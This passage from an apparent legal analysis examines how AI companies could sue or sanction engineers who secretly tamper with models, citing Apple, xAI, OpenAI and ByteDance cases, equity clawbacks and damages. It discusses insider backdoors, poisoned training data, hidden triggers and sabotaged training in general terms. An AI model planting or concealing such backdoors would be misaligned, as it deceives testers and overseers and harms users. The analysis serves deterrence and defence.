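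The confidentiality agreement is more useful. Apple (2025) quotes one in its complaint against Di Liu, a product design engineer on the Vision Pro headset, who signed it as a condition of his job. The agreement defines "Proprietary Information" to include software, source code and any other material about Apple's products. A similar definition at an AI company would easily cover weights and training data.

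| Term in Apple's agreement | How tampering might breach it | The engineer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Use proprietary information only as the job requires | She used the weights or data to install a backdoor, which was no part of her job | Editing those files was exactly her job |
| Use best efforts to protect it against "disclosure, misuse, loss, or theft" | Subversion misuses the weights, and sabotage spoils them | The company still has every file, and no outsider saw one |
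| Follow company policies on proprietary information | She avoided a required review of a change to the data | That policy was about quality, not secrecy |
| Avoid "activities that conflict with any employment obligations to Apple" | Damaging a model conflicts with her duty to do her work honestly | This term is about outside work |
| Return all documents on leaving | Probably no breach | She took nothing |

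The word in this table that helps the company most is "misuse". An engineer who trains a model to favour her own investments has misused its weights in any ordinary sense, whether or not she disclosed the weights to anyone. Sabotage is a little harder to cover, because "loss" might mean losing a file but not ruining its contents.

The term on conflicting activities looks like the broadest of the five. Apple says the agreement barred Liu from taking any action against the company's interests while he worked there, but the words it quotes don't go that far. The term appears beside a ban on competing work and a ban on conflicting agreements, so a court could read it as a rule about second jobs. It also applies only if the activity conflicts with some other "employment obligation", which the company would have to identify.

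The invention-assignment clause normally requires an employee to disclose anything she invents in her job and transfer the rights to the company. An engineer who devises a new way to hide a model's loyalty from testers has arguably made an invention and failed to disclose it. The clause would be an odd basis for a tampering case, but it does give the company a ground for demanding her notes and code.

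#### Conduct and security policies

Company policies often cover tampering more directly than employment contracts do. Tampering would breach a code of conduct, which will usually forbid dishonesty and damage to company property, and any security policy that requires a second person to approve dataset changes.

It is less certain whether the company can sue an engineer for breaching a policy. Employers often state that their policies are not contracts, so that they can change them freely, and an engineer could use that statement in her defence. It is safer for the signed agreement to make particular policies binding. Apple's agreement does this only for policies on proprietary information, so an engineer could still dispute whether a rule on testing models before release was binding.

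Even a policy that isn't a contract can help, as Morgan Stanley's rule that employees report their own violations did in the *Skowron* case.

### Why trade-secret law fits theft better than tampering

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors don't know it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal statute, lets the secret's owner sue someone who wrongly acquires, discloses or uses it.

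Tampering is hard to treat as wrongful acquisition or disclosure of a secret. The company gave the engineer the weights and data for her work, so she did not acquire them wrongly, and she may disclose nothing. The company would have to argue that she "used" its secret training methods for a purpose it never allowed. A court might accept that argument, but it would be stretching a law that protects secrecy, because the weights are as secret as they were before the tampering and the company has instead lost a model that works properly or is honest with its users.

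Still, AI companies and their lawyers are most familiar with trade-secret suits. According to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, companies rely on these suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection. A company that discovers tampering may well bring the same claims out of habit.

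#### Apple's suit against Chang Liu and OpenAI

Apple's largest case of this kind is a good test of how far those claims extend. In a complaint filed in federal court in San Jose on 10 July, Apple (2026) accuses OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees of taking secrets about consumer devices. (Chang Liu, one of the two, is not the Di Liu of the 2025 suit.)

Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years. Apple alleges that he kept a company laptop and found, about two and a half weeks later, that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. While designing hardware for OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including one compilation of more than a thousand pages. He also allegedly coached a friend who still worked at Apple on copying files without alerting its security team. Tang Tan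 had been a vice-president at Apple and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he asked job candidates to bring real parts to their interviews.

Apple makes six claims. Four are for misappropriation of trade secrets, against Liu, Tan, OpenAI and io Products. The other two are for breach of contract, against Liu and Tan. Apple did not sue either man for breach of the duty of loyalty or ask for any of their pay back. That may be because most of what it alleges against Liu happened after he left Apple's employment.

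Apple has not proved its allegations. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's secrets. At a hearing on 14 October 2026, the judge indicated that he would probably rule for Apple, and OpenAI promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since amended its complaint to allege the theft of 481 trade secrets, as Clough (2026) reports in *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware*. The trial is due to begin in July 2027.

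#### Apple's claims applied to tampering

Most of the court orders Apple requests in its complaint would be useless to an AI company suing the hypothetical engineer. She has no files to return and no new employer to keep them from. A reasonable royalty, the price she would have paid for permission to use the secrets, makes little sense when she only damaged them. If nobody paid her, she has no unjust gain to hand over. The company could still ask for its actual losses and for an order to stop her from destroying evidence.

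The employer would also have one advantage over Apple, which complains that it cannot see what happened inside OpenAI. An engineer who tampers with a model does so on her employer's machines, so the altered files and the logs should be there unless she has wiped them.

Apple's 2025 suit against Di Liu is a better model for a tampering case. Apple alleges that he told colleagues he was leaving for his family and his health when he already had a job offer from Snap, and that he copied thousands of files to his personal storage three days before he left. Apple claimed only breach of contract, so it doesn't need to sue Snap or prove that any particular file was a trade secret. An AI company could likewise sue for breach of contract over misuse of its weights, without having to show that tampering is a kind of misappropriation.

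A company that suspects a competitor was behind the tampering would also have to prove the competitor's involvement. xAI sued OpenAI over an engineer, Xuechen Li, who had agreed to join OpenAI and had allegedly copied xAI's files. The judge permanently dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its staff knew he had disclosed any (Konduparty, 2026). By the same reasoning, showing that a competitor gained from a damaged model and later offered the engineer a job would not be enough without evidence such as a payment or a message.

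Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is not illegal in California. But he says it would be a problem for OpenAI if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them.

Lawyers' practical advice from the Apple case is also about people who leave, so it doesn't address an engineer who tampers with a model and stays. Mondaq recommends cutting off an employee's access and checking their devices as soon as they resign. Apple seems to have learned to do this. The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’* reports that Apple let Tan stay through February 2024 after he gave notice in late 2023, but quickly escorted out an executive who was leaving for OpenAI in 2026.

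### A promise not to tamper

An AI company could close most of these gaps by adding a short term to the agreement that every engineer signs. It might read like this:

> The employee will not change a model's weights, training data, reward function or tests, or get anyone else to change them, for a purpose she knows the company has not approved. She will not hide such a change or its purpose from the people who review or test the model. If she learns that anyone, including herself, has made such a change, she will promptly tell the model integrity team or the general counsel.

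The wording is only a sketch. A real version would have to define "model" and "approved", and say that nothing in it stops her from reporting a danger or a crime to the authorities.

#### What it would add to the duty of loyalty

A contractual promise not to tamper with models would bind every engineer who signs it, whatever her motive and whether or not a court thinks she holds a position of trust. Under the Restatement of Employment Law, an engineer who ruins a model out of spite, or cripples it because she thinks it is dangerous, could argue that she did not compete, steal or engage in self-dealing. That argument would not help her if her contract forbade the change itself.

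The promise to disclose would have its largest effect when an employee stays silent. As DeMott explained, an employee who is not a fiduciary has no duty to volunteer information unless an agreement imposes one. If the hypothetical engineer's contract contained this promise, her months of silence would be a separate breach.

A reporting duty could raise what she owes under New Jersey's rule from about $185,000 to $1.6 million. It does not guarantee the higher figure, because a judge could treat her silence as one continuing breach and still think it less serious than the tampering. But it gives the company a much better argument than the duty of loyalty alone. In New York, it would serve the same purpose as Morgan Stanley's code of conduct did against Skowron.

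The promise also helps when a vice-president secretly orders a backdoor. If the contract names a team that must approve unusual changes, an engineer who accepts such an order from one executive and agrees to hide it from the testers can hardly claim she thought the company had approved it. The promise also helps an honest engineer, because she can report the order to that team.

A contract claim alone, though, recovers only the company's provable losses. If the company finds a backdoor before anyone uses it, those may come to little more than the cost of the investigation and of retraining the model. The company should therefore keep its loyalty claim as well. The contract should also state that the promise adds to the engineer's other duties, or her lawyer may argue that the parties meant the contract to list all of them. The California court in *Guild Mortgage* was unreceptive to an argument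 of that kind, but there is no downside to including the statement.

#### Where it could be too vague

Post-training engineers change models as part of their job. A carelessly worded promise, such as "no unauthorised changes to any model", would soon put most of them in breach. They try things on copies, fix a broken dataset late at night and tell a colleague in the morning, or approve an AI coding tool's change after only skimming it. Much of this work is done without formal approval, and the company would not want it to stop.

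If a company's rules put everyone in breach, it can choose whom to accuse. OpenAI makes this complaint in its counterclaims against Apple, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. OpenAI says that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, gives them no orderly way to separate work files from personal ones when they leave, and can then accuse almost any of them of theft. Apple replies that its case is about deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident. Whoever is right, an AI company with an over-broad tampering clause would invite the same accusation, and a jury might be more willing to believe an engineer who said she was singled out.

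The sketch is meant to avoid this, because an engineer breaches it only if she knows that the company has not approved the *purpose* of the change. That covers a backdoor but not an informal experiment meant to improve the model. The drawback is that the company has to prove what she knew, but it would have to do this anyway for forfeiture in New York, where an employee does not lose her pay for an honest mistake.

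Some cases in the middle will be hard. An engineer may think the company's model refuses too many harmless questions, and quietly reduce the number of refusals in its training data after her manager has told her to leave them alone. She believes the change improves the product, and she is not serving her own interests or anyone else's. Under the sketch she is in breach, because she knows the company rejected her purpose. That result seems right, but few people would call her conduct sabotage, and the company would be unwise to respond as if it were.

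#### Honest reporting

A duty to report can also discourage reporting. Suppose an engineer discovers in May that a filter she wrote in March has been deleting safety examples from the training data. If her contract treats any unapproved change as a breach, telling the company means admitting to a two-month breach and risking millions of dollars in unvested shares. She may quietly fix the filter and hope nobody looks. The company would then keep using a model trained on the bad data.

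The company could promise that nobody will lose her job or shares over a mistake she reports, even if she reports it late. Most of what people report will be mistakes, so that promise is probably worth more to the company than the right to punish people for them.

Deciding what to offer someone who tampered on purpose is harder. A promise of complete forgiveness would get the company information it badly needs, such as the phrase that triggers a backdoor. But it would also let an engineer tamper knowing that she could confess and keep everything if an investigator came close. One compromise would be to dismiss her, so that she loses her unvested shares, but let her keep her vested shares if she confesses before anyone suspects her and helps undo the change.

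The sketch also gives colleagues some protection by requiring them to report only what they have learned, not everything they suspect. An engineer who waits a week to confirm an odd result has not hidden anything, and if the company dismisses her for the delay, the rest of the team will learn never to admit that they noticed something. Some real tampering will go unreported for a time under this rule, but a duty to report every suspicion would probably be worse, because models behave strangely very often and the integrity team would have to read every report.

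### Dismissal and unvested shares

The simplest financial sanction is the loss of unvested shares, which requires no lawsuit. Share grants that vest with service normally stop vesting when the employee leaves, whatever the reason. If the company dismisses the hypothetical engineer on the day it discovers the tampering, she loses her $2.4 million in unvested shares, and the company does not have to prove a loss or persuade a court that her silence was disloyal.

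California's wage statutes are also less of an obstacle here, because section 221 concerns wages already paid and the company has not yet paid her these shares. She could argue that she had earned part of the next instalment by working towards it, but that argument is weak if the grant expressly gives her nothing before the vesting date.

Many share plans and contracts separate dismissal "for cause" from other dismissals. The distinction may not matter for ordinary unvested shares, which a dismissed engineer loses either way, but it matters for extras such as severance pay or faster vesting if the company is bought. Definitions of cause usually include dishonesty and serious breach of contract, and tampering is both. Under a definition that requires a criminal conviction or proven damage to the business, an engineer who planted a backdoor would keep these extras if she denied everything and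 nobody could show what the backdoor had done. A company that has engineers promise not to tamper should list breaking that promise as cause.

Her shares vest at $1.2 million a year, which is $300,000 at each vesting date if they vest quarterly. If the company leaves her in place for a month to gather evidence, a vesting date may fall in that month and she would receive that $300,000. The company can avoid this if the plan allows it to pause vesting while it investigates, but a pause would also tell her that she is a suspect.

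The same power can also hurt an innocent engineer. If thirty people had access to the altered data and the company dismisses the wrong one, she loses $2.4 million without a hearing and has to sue to recover it under a contract that let the company dismiss her at any time. A fair plan would pause vesting for everyone under suspicion, give each of them a chance to answer, and restore the missed shares to anyone the company clears. This also helps the company, because engineers who fear a false accusation will not want to help with an investigation.

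### Taking back vested shares

An engineer can avoid forfeiting unvested shares by waiting until they vest before she tampers with a model. CCN's *Elon Musk* reports xAI's allegation that Li copied its secrets the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and resigned three days later. The hypothetical engineer already owns the $1.2 million of shares that vested between March 2026 and March 2027, so the company needs a clawback term or a court's forfeiture order to recover them.

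A clawback term can settle questions that New York's cases leave open, such as whether an engineer forfeits shares that the company promised her before the tampering and delivered after it. The term can cover any share that vests after the first act of tampering, regardless of when the company granted it. It can also specify whether she owes the shares themselves, their value on the vesting date, or the price she sold them for.

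Clawback terms often reach back a set time from discovery, but for secret tampering the period should run from the act. A one-year term would just cover the engineer, since the company found out exactly a year after she began. If discovery had taken two years, she would have kept the first year's shares because she had hidden the change for longer.

Such a term might be unenforceable in California, because a private agreement generally cannot set aside the wage statutes. If vested shares count as wages, section 221 would be an obstacle to a clawback, as it is to an action to recover salary. The company would have the stronger argument if the clause were limited to proven tampering and a court had ordered the repayment, but the weaker one if it simply cancelled the shares and waited for the engineer to sue.

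A company's power to cancel an engineer's shares depends partly on whether they trade publicly. A private company keeps its own share register and often controls when staff may sell, so it can block a sale or cancel a holding on its own. Once the shares trade publicly, an engineer can sell them on the day they vest, leaving the company with a claim for money against someone who may have spent it. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and others are likely to follow, so blocking sales and cancelling holdings will probably become less useful as remedies.

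#### OpenAI's power to cancel vested equity

OpenAI once had a power of this sort but gave up much of it in 2024, after a public dispute about departing employees who might criticise the company. The dispute did not involve tampering.

OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that barred them from disparaging the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Under a separate letter, those with vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep the units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when former employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. The company that held OpenAI's equity also had very wide authority under its own documents to take units back or stop former employees from selling them.

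OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". In his statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a term on cancelling equity but said he had not known about it. He also said that the company had never used the term, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

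OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed. It said it would not enforce their promises not to disparage it or recruit its staff, and would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

A spokesperson said that OpenAI "never will take away vested equity", but it is unclear whether this would protect a saboteur. An engineer who had tampered with a model could quote the statement in court. OpenAI would answer that it was talking about people who refused to sign an exit agreement, and that nobody reading the statement in 2024 would have thought of sabotage. This is the more natural reading, but the statement has no exception for misconduct. OpenAI would have a stronger case against a saboteur if its share documents contained an explicit one.

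Engineers may also distrust any new clawback term because of this episode. OpenAI's power was broad enough to punish people for almost anything, and it became public knowledge because the company had used it to threaten people who wanted to be free to criticise it. A clause against tampering could be abused in the same way if the company alone decided who had tampered. An engineer who lost her shares for an "unapproved change" a month after complaining about safety would have good reason to suspect that the two were connected.

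A narrower clause would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only to deliberate tampering, require a finding by a court or an arbitrator before the company takes anything, and exempt anything the engineer says about the company. This would be slower than using OpenAI's old power, but only for shares the engineer already owns, because the company can already act quickly on unvested shares.

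### Liquidated damages

The company could also include a liquidated damages term, which sets in advance the sum an engineer would owe for tampering, so that nobody has to calculate the loss afterwards. American courts generally enforce such a term if the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure. They refuse if the sum is a penalty meant to frighten the engineer into keeping the contract.

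Tampering meets the half of this test that requires the loss to be hard to measure, because the harm from a secretly altered model is very difficult to quantify. But the loss also varies enormously. Changing a few hundred examples in a test model might lose the company a day's work, while a backdoor in a released product might lose it its largest customers. If a contract charges $5 million in either case, a court could easily conclude that nobody had tried to estimate the loss.

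A formula would be easier to defend than a single sum. The contract could charge the engineer for investigators' hours and, at a stated price, for the computing time needed to retrain the model from the last clean copy. The company will certainly have these costs, and they rise with the seriousness of the change. The formula would leave out lost sales and harm to users, which are the largest losses and the ones that most need an estimate.

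An agreed sum can also protect the person who broke the contract, because it normally replaces the ordinary damages for that breach. If the engineer's contract set the sum at one year's salary of $400,000, she would owe only that amount for a backdoor that cost the company $50 million. In California, the company could not safely collect the money by withholding her last pay cheques, because the wage statutes would apply to them whatever the contract said.

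## Damages, bribes and collecting a judgment

Unless the contract fixes a sum in advance, an employer seeking compensation for a tampered model has to prove what the tampering cost. New York's forfeiture rule requires no such proof, but it covers only the engineer's pay, and a bad model can do far more harm than that. In 2026 employers in Hong Kong and Singapore claimed large losses from disloyal staff and recovered little or nothing. Even a company that wins a large judgment may find that the engineer can't pay it, so it will also want to know whether anybody paid her to tamper.

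### Breach, causation and amount

To win compensatory damages, the company must prove that the engineer broke a promise or a duty, that this caused a loss, and how large the loss was. In a contract claim, the court tries to put the company where it would have been if she had kept her promise, but excludes losses that nobody could have foreseen when she signed. An engineer at an AI laboratory would struggle to argue that the cost of removing a backdoor was unforeseeable. The court can add punitive damages in a tort claim if she acted maliciously, but normally not for a breach of contract alone.

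American courts generally require stronger proof that a loss occurred than of its exact size. Once the company has shown that it lost something, it can offer a reasonable estimate of the amount, and judges are reluctant to let a wrongdoer benefit from uncertainty she created, for example by wiping her logs. The estimate must still be based on facts, and the company cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. If it keeps selling a model for two months after finding a backdoor in it, it will probably have to bear the losses from those months.

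Causation is easier to prove for a backdoor than for sabotage. The company can give the model a request with the trigger and the same request without it, and show the court the difference. If a model writes slightly worse code than expected, the cause could be sabotage, but it could also be poor data, faulty chips or a training method that didn't work. The most convincing test would be to train the model again without the altered examples. Training involves randomness, so even two runs on the same data differ a little, and the company might need several runs to rule out chance. It could save money by testing smaller models, but the engineer's lawyer would argue that small models are a poor guide to large ones.

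### What a tampered model costs

Suppose the engineer's company finds the tampering in March 2027 and decides to repeat the post-training. The figures below are invented, but the kinds of loss are realistic.

| Loss | Amount | Difficulty of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the training run on 2,000 chips for ten days, at $2.50 per chip per hour | $1.2 million | Low, if the company keeps good usage logs |
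| Six employees investigating for eight weeks, at $200 an hour | $384,000 | Moderate, because the company would have paid them anyway |
| An outside security firm | $500,000 | Low, because there are invoices |
| A customer that cancels a $10 million contract | $3 million in profit | High, unless the customer gives the tampering as its reason |
| Customers who never signed up | Unknown | Very high |
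| Damage to the company's reputation | Unknown | Very high |

The company has good evidence for about $2.1 million of this. It can't also claim for the original training run, because it would have paid for one of the two runs even without the tampering. It can't claim the full $10 million for the lost contract either, because it no longer has the expense of serving that customer.

The engineer could dispute even the $1.2 million. If the company owns its chips, she would say that the second run cost it only electricity. The company would answer that the chips could have been training something else, and it could support that with a schedule of projects waiting for them. She might also say that the model was a year old and due for replacement, so nobody needed to repair it. That is a serious argument because AI companies replace models so quickly. It is weaker if the company trained the new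 model on the old one's answers, because the fault may have passed to the new model.

Lost customers are the largest item of damages and the hardest to prove. Customers may also leave because a competitor has released a better model or cut its price, and sales of AI products vary widely from month to month even without sabotage. Some customers will say why they are leaving if the tampering becomes public, but if it stays secret, the company has to infer from its sales figures that customers left because of a defect that neither they nor the company knew about at the time.

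### Two failures to prove a loss

Lewis Silkin's *When does a senior employee go too far* (2026) describes a Hong Kong law firm that sued a former salaried consultant, alleging that she had undercharged a major client, kept poor records and removed case files when she left. The firm claimed more than HK$15 million (about US$1.9 million). The judge dismissed the whole claim and ordered the firm to pay her costs.

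According to Mondaq, the consultant had broad authority to negotiate fees and write off time, so the judge was not satisfied that doing so breached her duties. The firm's time records also contained implausible entries, and the firm could not show that the client would have had to pay for the recorded hours. The firm proved that she broke its rules when she stopped keeping time sheets after resigning, but not that this cost it anything.

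An AI company could fail in similar ways. If its engineers routinely change training data without asking, it may struggle to show that a particular change exceeded the engineer's authority, although a hidden backdoor is much further from normal practice than a generous discount. Careless logs of computing time would be as little use as the law firm's time records. An engineer who skips a required review breaks a rule, as the consultant did with her time sheets, but causes no loss unless something harmful gets through.

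In *Korporatio Sing Pte. Ltd. v Wong Suet Mei, Michelle*, Teo (2026) readily found that Michelle Wong had been disloyal. She worked full-time for a Singapore firm that handles official filings for other companies and supplies them with directors and secretaries, and she also worked for a direct competitor without her employer's approval. The employer claimed S$208,342.77 for this.

Part of the claim was for working time she had diverted to the competitor. One of the employer's directors estimated that her work for the employer took 29 hours a month, assumed a working month of 160 hours, and concluded that she had spent the remaining 82 per cent of her time on the competitor's business. He applied that percentage to S$145,785.04 of her pay and calculated a loss of S$119,354.21.

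Teo rejected the calculation. The director had no objective basis for his estimates and was not an independent expert. His figures began in July 2021, before Wong signed her contract and almost a year before she started working for the competitor. He also had no evidence that she had failed to do any of her own work. Teo awarded S$100 in nominal damages, a token sum for a breach with no proven loss.

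Teo contrasted an earlier case in which a man used his colleagues for about five days to sell fruit juice and prepare marketing materials for his private business. They plainly couldn't do their own jobs at the same time, so the employer recovered S$38,212.59 for their pay.

The hypothetical engineer did her ordinary work while she altered the model, so the company can't simply treat six weeks of her salary as its loss and would have to seek forfeiture instead. But the colleagues who later spend eight weeks looking for the fault resemble the ones who sold fruit juice, and the company has a reasonable claim for their time if it can name the projects they had to leave.

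Wong's employer also claimed S$112,750 for losing the chance to win the competitor as a client. A claimant in Singapore need not show that such a chance was above 50%, but the chance must be real, and the court needs evidence of how likely it was. The employer had neither a real chance nor such evidence, and it claimed the full price of the work as if it would certainly have won the client. An AI company would make the same mistake if it claimed the full value of every sale its sales team had hoped for while the model was performing badly.

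Rakshika (2026), in *Employee moonlighting breach in Singapore corporate services case*, reports that Wong ultimately had to pay S$14,683.33 and that her employer owed her S$3,200 in salary. Almost all of the S$14,683.33 was for appointments as a director or secretary that she did not complete. Her contract set an annual price for those appointments, so there was little to estimate. A formula for the cost of retraining in an engineer's contract could also reduce the need for estimates.

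### ByteDance's suit against an intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has brought a lawsuit unusually similar to the one an AI company would bring against the hypothetical engineer. According to *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin), the company alleged that an intern, Tian Keyu, altered code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a model's training because he was unhappy with how ByteDance had allocated resources. It dismissed him in August. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (then about $1.1 million) for its losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology.

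凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract, but rejected the company's main claim, for 8 million yuan in tort, and its request for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

It is unclear what the 500,000 yuan was for. Tian, who considers the amount fair, says it equals his pay from three years as an intern plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. But IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the loss of all his pay separately from the 500,000 yuan. If Tian is right, the award looks more like forfeiture than compensation, and it would be harsher than New York's rule, which lets an employee keep what she earned before her first disloyal act.

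The two sides also disagree about the facts that would determine ByteDance's loss. Tian admits interfering with another intern's programs, but says he did it by hand about five times over roughly ten days. Three researchers from the affected projects vouch by name for a document that describes four months of disruption to LlamaGen, an interns' research project that used no more than 100 chips, and Goku, a much larger effort to build a video model.

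By a rough calculation, running 100 chips without a break for four months at an assumed price of $2 an hour each would cost a little under $600,000. That is about half of the 8 million yuan ByteDance claimed, and the interference can have wasted only some of it. To reach the full amount, the company would need either a large loss on Goku or a great deal of staff time. Yet according to Wang and Jin, ByteDance said publicly that the tampering affected only one research project.

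The researchers' document does describe a lot of wasted staff time. From May to July 2024, the Goku team kept checking logs, restarting jobs and trying other machines, because an intermittent fault could come from the chips, the data, the settings or the code. On 30 July they found suspicious changes to the data-loading code on one machine. Only the machine's owner and Tian appeared in its login records. According to the document, Tian also took part in the meetings where the team tried to find the fault. If a company could prove that an engineer did this, it would have strong evidence that she knowingly caused the cost of the investigation.

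The same document accuses Tian of presenting PixArt, an openly available image model, as the product of his own project. It also says the team later had to redo the training. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the document when 凤凰网 published its report.

A company's public statements can also weaken its claim for damages. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that ByteDance dismissed rumours that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. Its claim for $1.1 million is consistent with that denial. But if a company tells customers and investors that tampering did no serious harm and then sues the engineer for $50 million, it should expect the engineer's lawyer to use those statements against it at trial.

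Another Beijing case produced a small sum even though there was much less doubt about what had happened. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer surnamed Wang ran a command in September 2024 that deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files, including training material and models. He admitted the deletion but said he thought the data was useless, while prosecutors concluded that he was making room to run someone else's model on the company's machines. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, or about $30,000. That seems very little given that the company had stopped its projects and spent heavily on staff and computing to recover, though Chinese awards are a poor guide to what an American jury would do.

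### Taking back a bribe

A bribe is easier to recover than a loss because the company doesn't have to measure the harm. Under *Lamdin* in New York, and probably under section 2860 of the Labor Code in California, an engineer who takes $200,000 from a competitor to weaken a model has to hand the money over to the company even if the tampering fails.

The company can also claim what she bought with the bribe. If she put the $200,000 into shares that are now worth $500,000, it can ask the court to treat her as holding them on its behalf, a remedy called a constructive trust. If the shares have fallen to $50,000, it would ask for the original $200,000 instead. To get the shares, it has to trace the bribe into them, which is difficult if she paid the money into the same account as her salary and spent from it for a year.

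Some bribes are hard to value. A competitor might promise the engineer a job, give her brother a consulting contract, or offer her options in a private company that may turn out to be worthless. A foreign intelligence service might promise money and never pay it, which would leave a court no gain to take from her even though she was just as disloyal.

The company can generally recover both the bribe and its losses, because the competitor's payment to the engineer did nothing to repair the model. A judge would stop it only from collecting twice for the same loss. In New York, the hypothetical engineer could owe $200,000 for the bribe, about $2.1 million for the losses if the company has good evidence of them, and up to $1.6 million in forfeited pay, for a total of up to about $3.9 million.

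### Suing whoever paid the engineer

The company would usually rather collect that money from a competitor than from an engineer. It can sue the payer for aiding her breach of duty. In most states it has to show that she breached a fiduciary duty, that the payer knew this, and that the payer gave her substantial help or encouragement. Paying for a backdoor surely counts as encouragement. But the payer may have a defence in a state that doesn't treat her as a fiduciary.

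A claim for inducing a breach of contract avoids that problem. The company has to show that the payer knew about the engineer's contract, deliberately got her to break it, and caused the company a loss as a result. The payer would know that she had a job, but might deny knowing what she had promised. That denial would be hard to believe if the company had published the standard promise its employees make not to tamper with models.

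In either claim, the main difficulty is likely to be proving who paid. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because xAI could not connect OpenAI to what its engineer had allegedly done, and a careful competitor would pay through a recruiter or a shell company. The engineer herself may be the best witness. A company might reasonably settle with her for much less than she owes in exchange for her messages and bank records, if these allow it to sue a competitor that can pay the full amount. Courts generally let a victim collect its whole loss from any one of the people who jointly caused it.

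A competitor may also have profited from the sabotage. If customers switched to its product because the damaged model wrote poor code, the sabotaged company can ask for the profit on those sales. But it then has to show why the customers switched, which is as hard as proving its own lost sales.

Other payers are less worth suing. Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, and a company that won under an exception would still have to find property it could seize. An activist group may have no money. If a vice-president ordered the backdoor for his own benefit, the company can sue him, and he is probably richer than the engineer.

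### Collecting from the engineer

Tesla's suit against Martin Tripp is an extreme example of the gap between what an employer claims and what the employee pays. Tripp was a process technician at Tesla's Gigafactory in Nevada until the company fired him in June 2018 and then sued him. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Tesla accused him of writing software to hack into its manufacturing system, stealing trade secrets and making false claims to reporters. Tripp described himself as a whistleblower.

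Tesla was seeking more than $167 million from Tripp, according to BM.GE's description of a filing in which his lawyers called the figure absurd. In November 2020 he agreed to pay $400,000 (Burnson, 2020, *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*), less than a quarter of one per cent of the claim.

Law360's *Ex Worker To Pay 400K To End Tesla Saboteur Feud* (2020) reports that the judge had ruled two months before the settlement that Tesla could pursue punitive damages, so Tesla wasn't settling because it was losing. The settlement also barred Tripp from disparaging Tesla, discussing his job there or entering its property, and Law Commentary's *Former Tesla employee to pay $400,000 to end lawsuit* reports that he admitted stealing trade secrets. Tesla may have valued those terms more than the money, and a factory technician could never have paid $167 million in any case.

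An AI engineer earns far more, but she may have less wealth than her salary suggests. The hypothetical engineer has received about $3.2 million in pay and shares since she joined in March 2025. She may have kept little more than half of that after tax, and she has had living expenses. If a New York court made her forfeit $1.6 million, it would base that figure on her pay before tax, so part of what she owed would already have gone to tax. She might recover some of that tax later, but the company would demand payment before then.

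Creditors also can't take most retirement accounts, and many states protect some of the value of a home. Federal law limits most creditors to about a quarter of a person's take-home pay, and some states protect more. If she found a job that left her $130,000 a year after tax, the company could collect at most $32,500 a year from her wages. At that rate, a debt of $1.6 million would take about 49 years to pay, before any interest.

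A debtor who cannot pay now may be able to pay later, however. Tian's start-up raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million two years after ByteDance dismissed him. That money belongs to the start-up, but a founder's own shares can be worth a great deal. A company with an unpaid judgment against a talented engineer should keep it in force instead of writing it off.

#### Levandowski's debt and Uber's payment for Ron

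A judgment may exceed even a very rich engineer's assets. Anthony Levandowski, a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, left with his colleague Lior Ron to start a competing business, which Uber later bought. An arbitration panel found that Levandowski had breached his duty of loyalty and his employment contract by misusing confidential information, according to Gizmodo. In March 2020 a San Francisco court confirmed a $179 million award to Google, as Dave reported for Reuters.

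Levandowski filed for bankruptcy the same day. FreightWaves reports that he listed assets of $50 million to $100 million and debts of $100 million to $500 million. Even if Google had been his only creditor, those assets would have covered 28 to 56 per cent of the award.

Google had more luck with Ron, who settled for $9.7 million. Business Insider reports that Uber, where he still worked, paid the whole sum. New employers sometimes promise to cover a recruit's legal costs and any judgment against him (an indemnity), which makes the old employer much more likely to collect.

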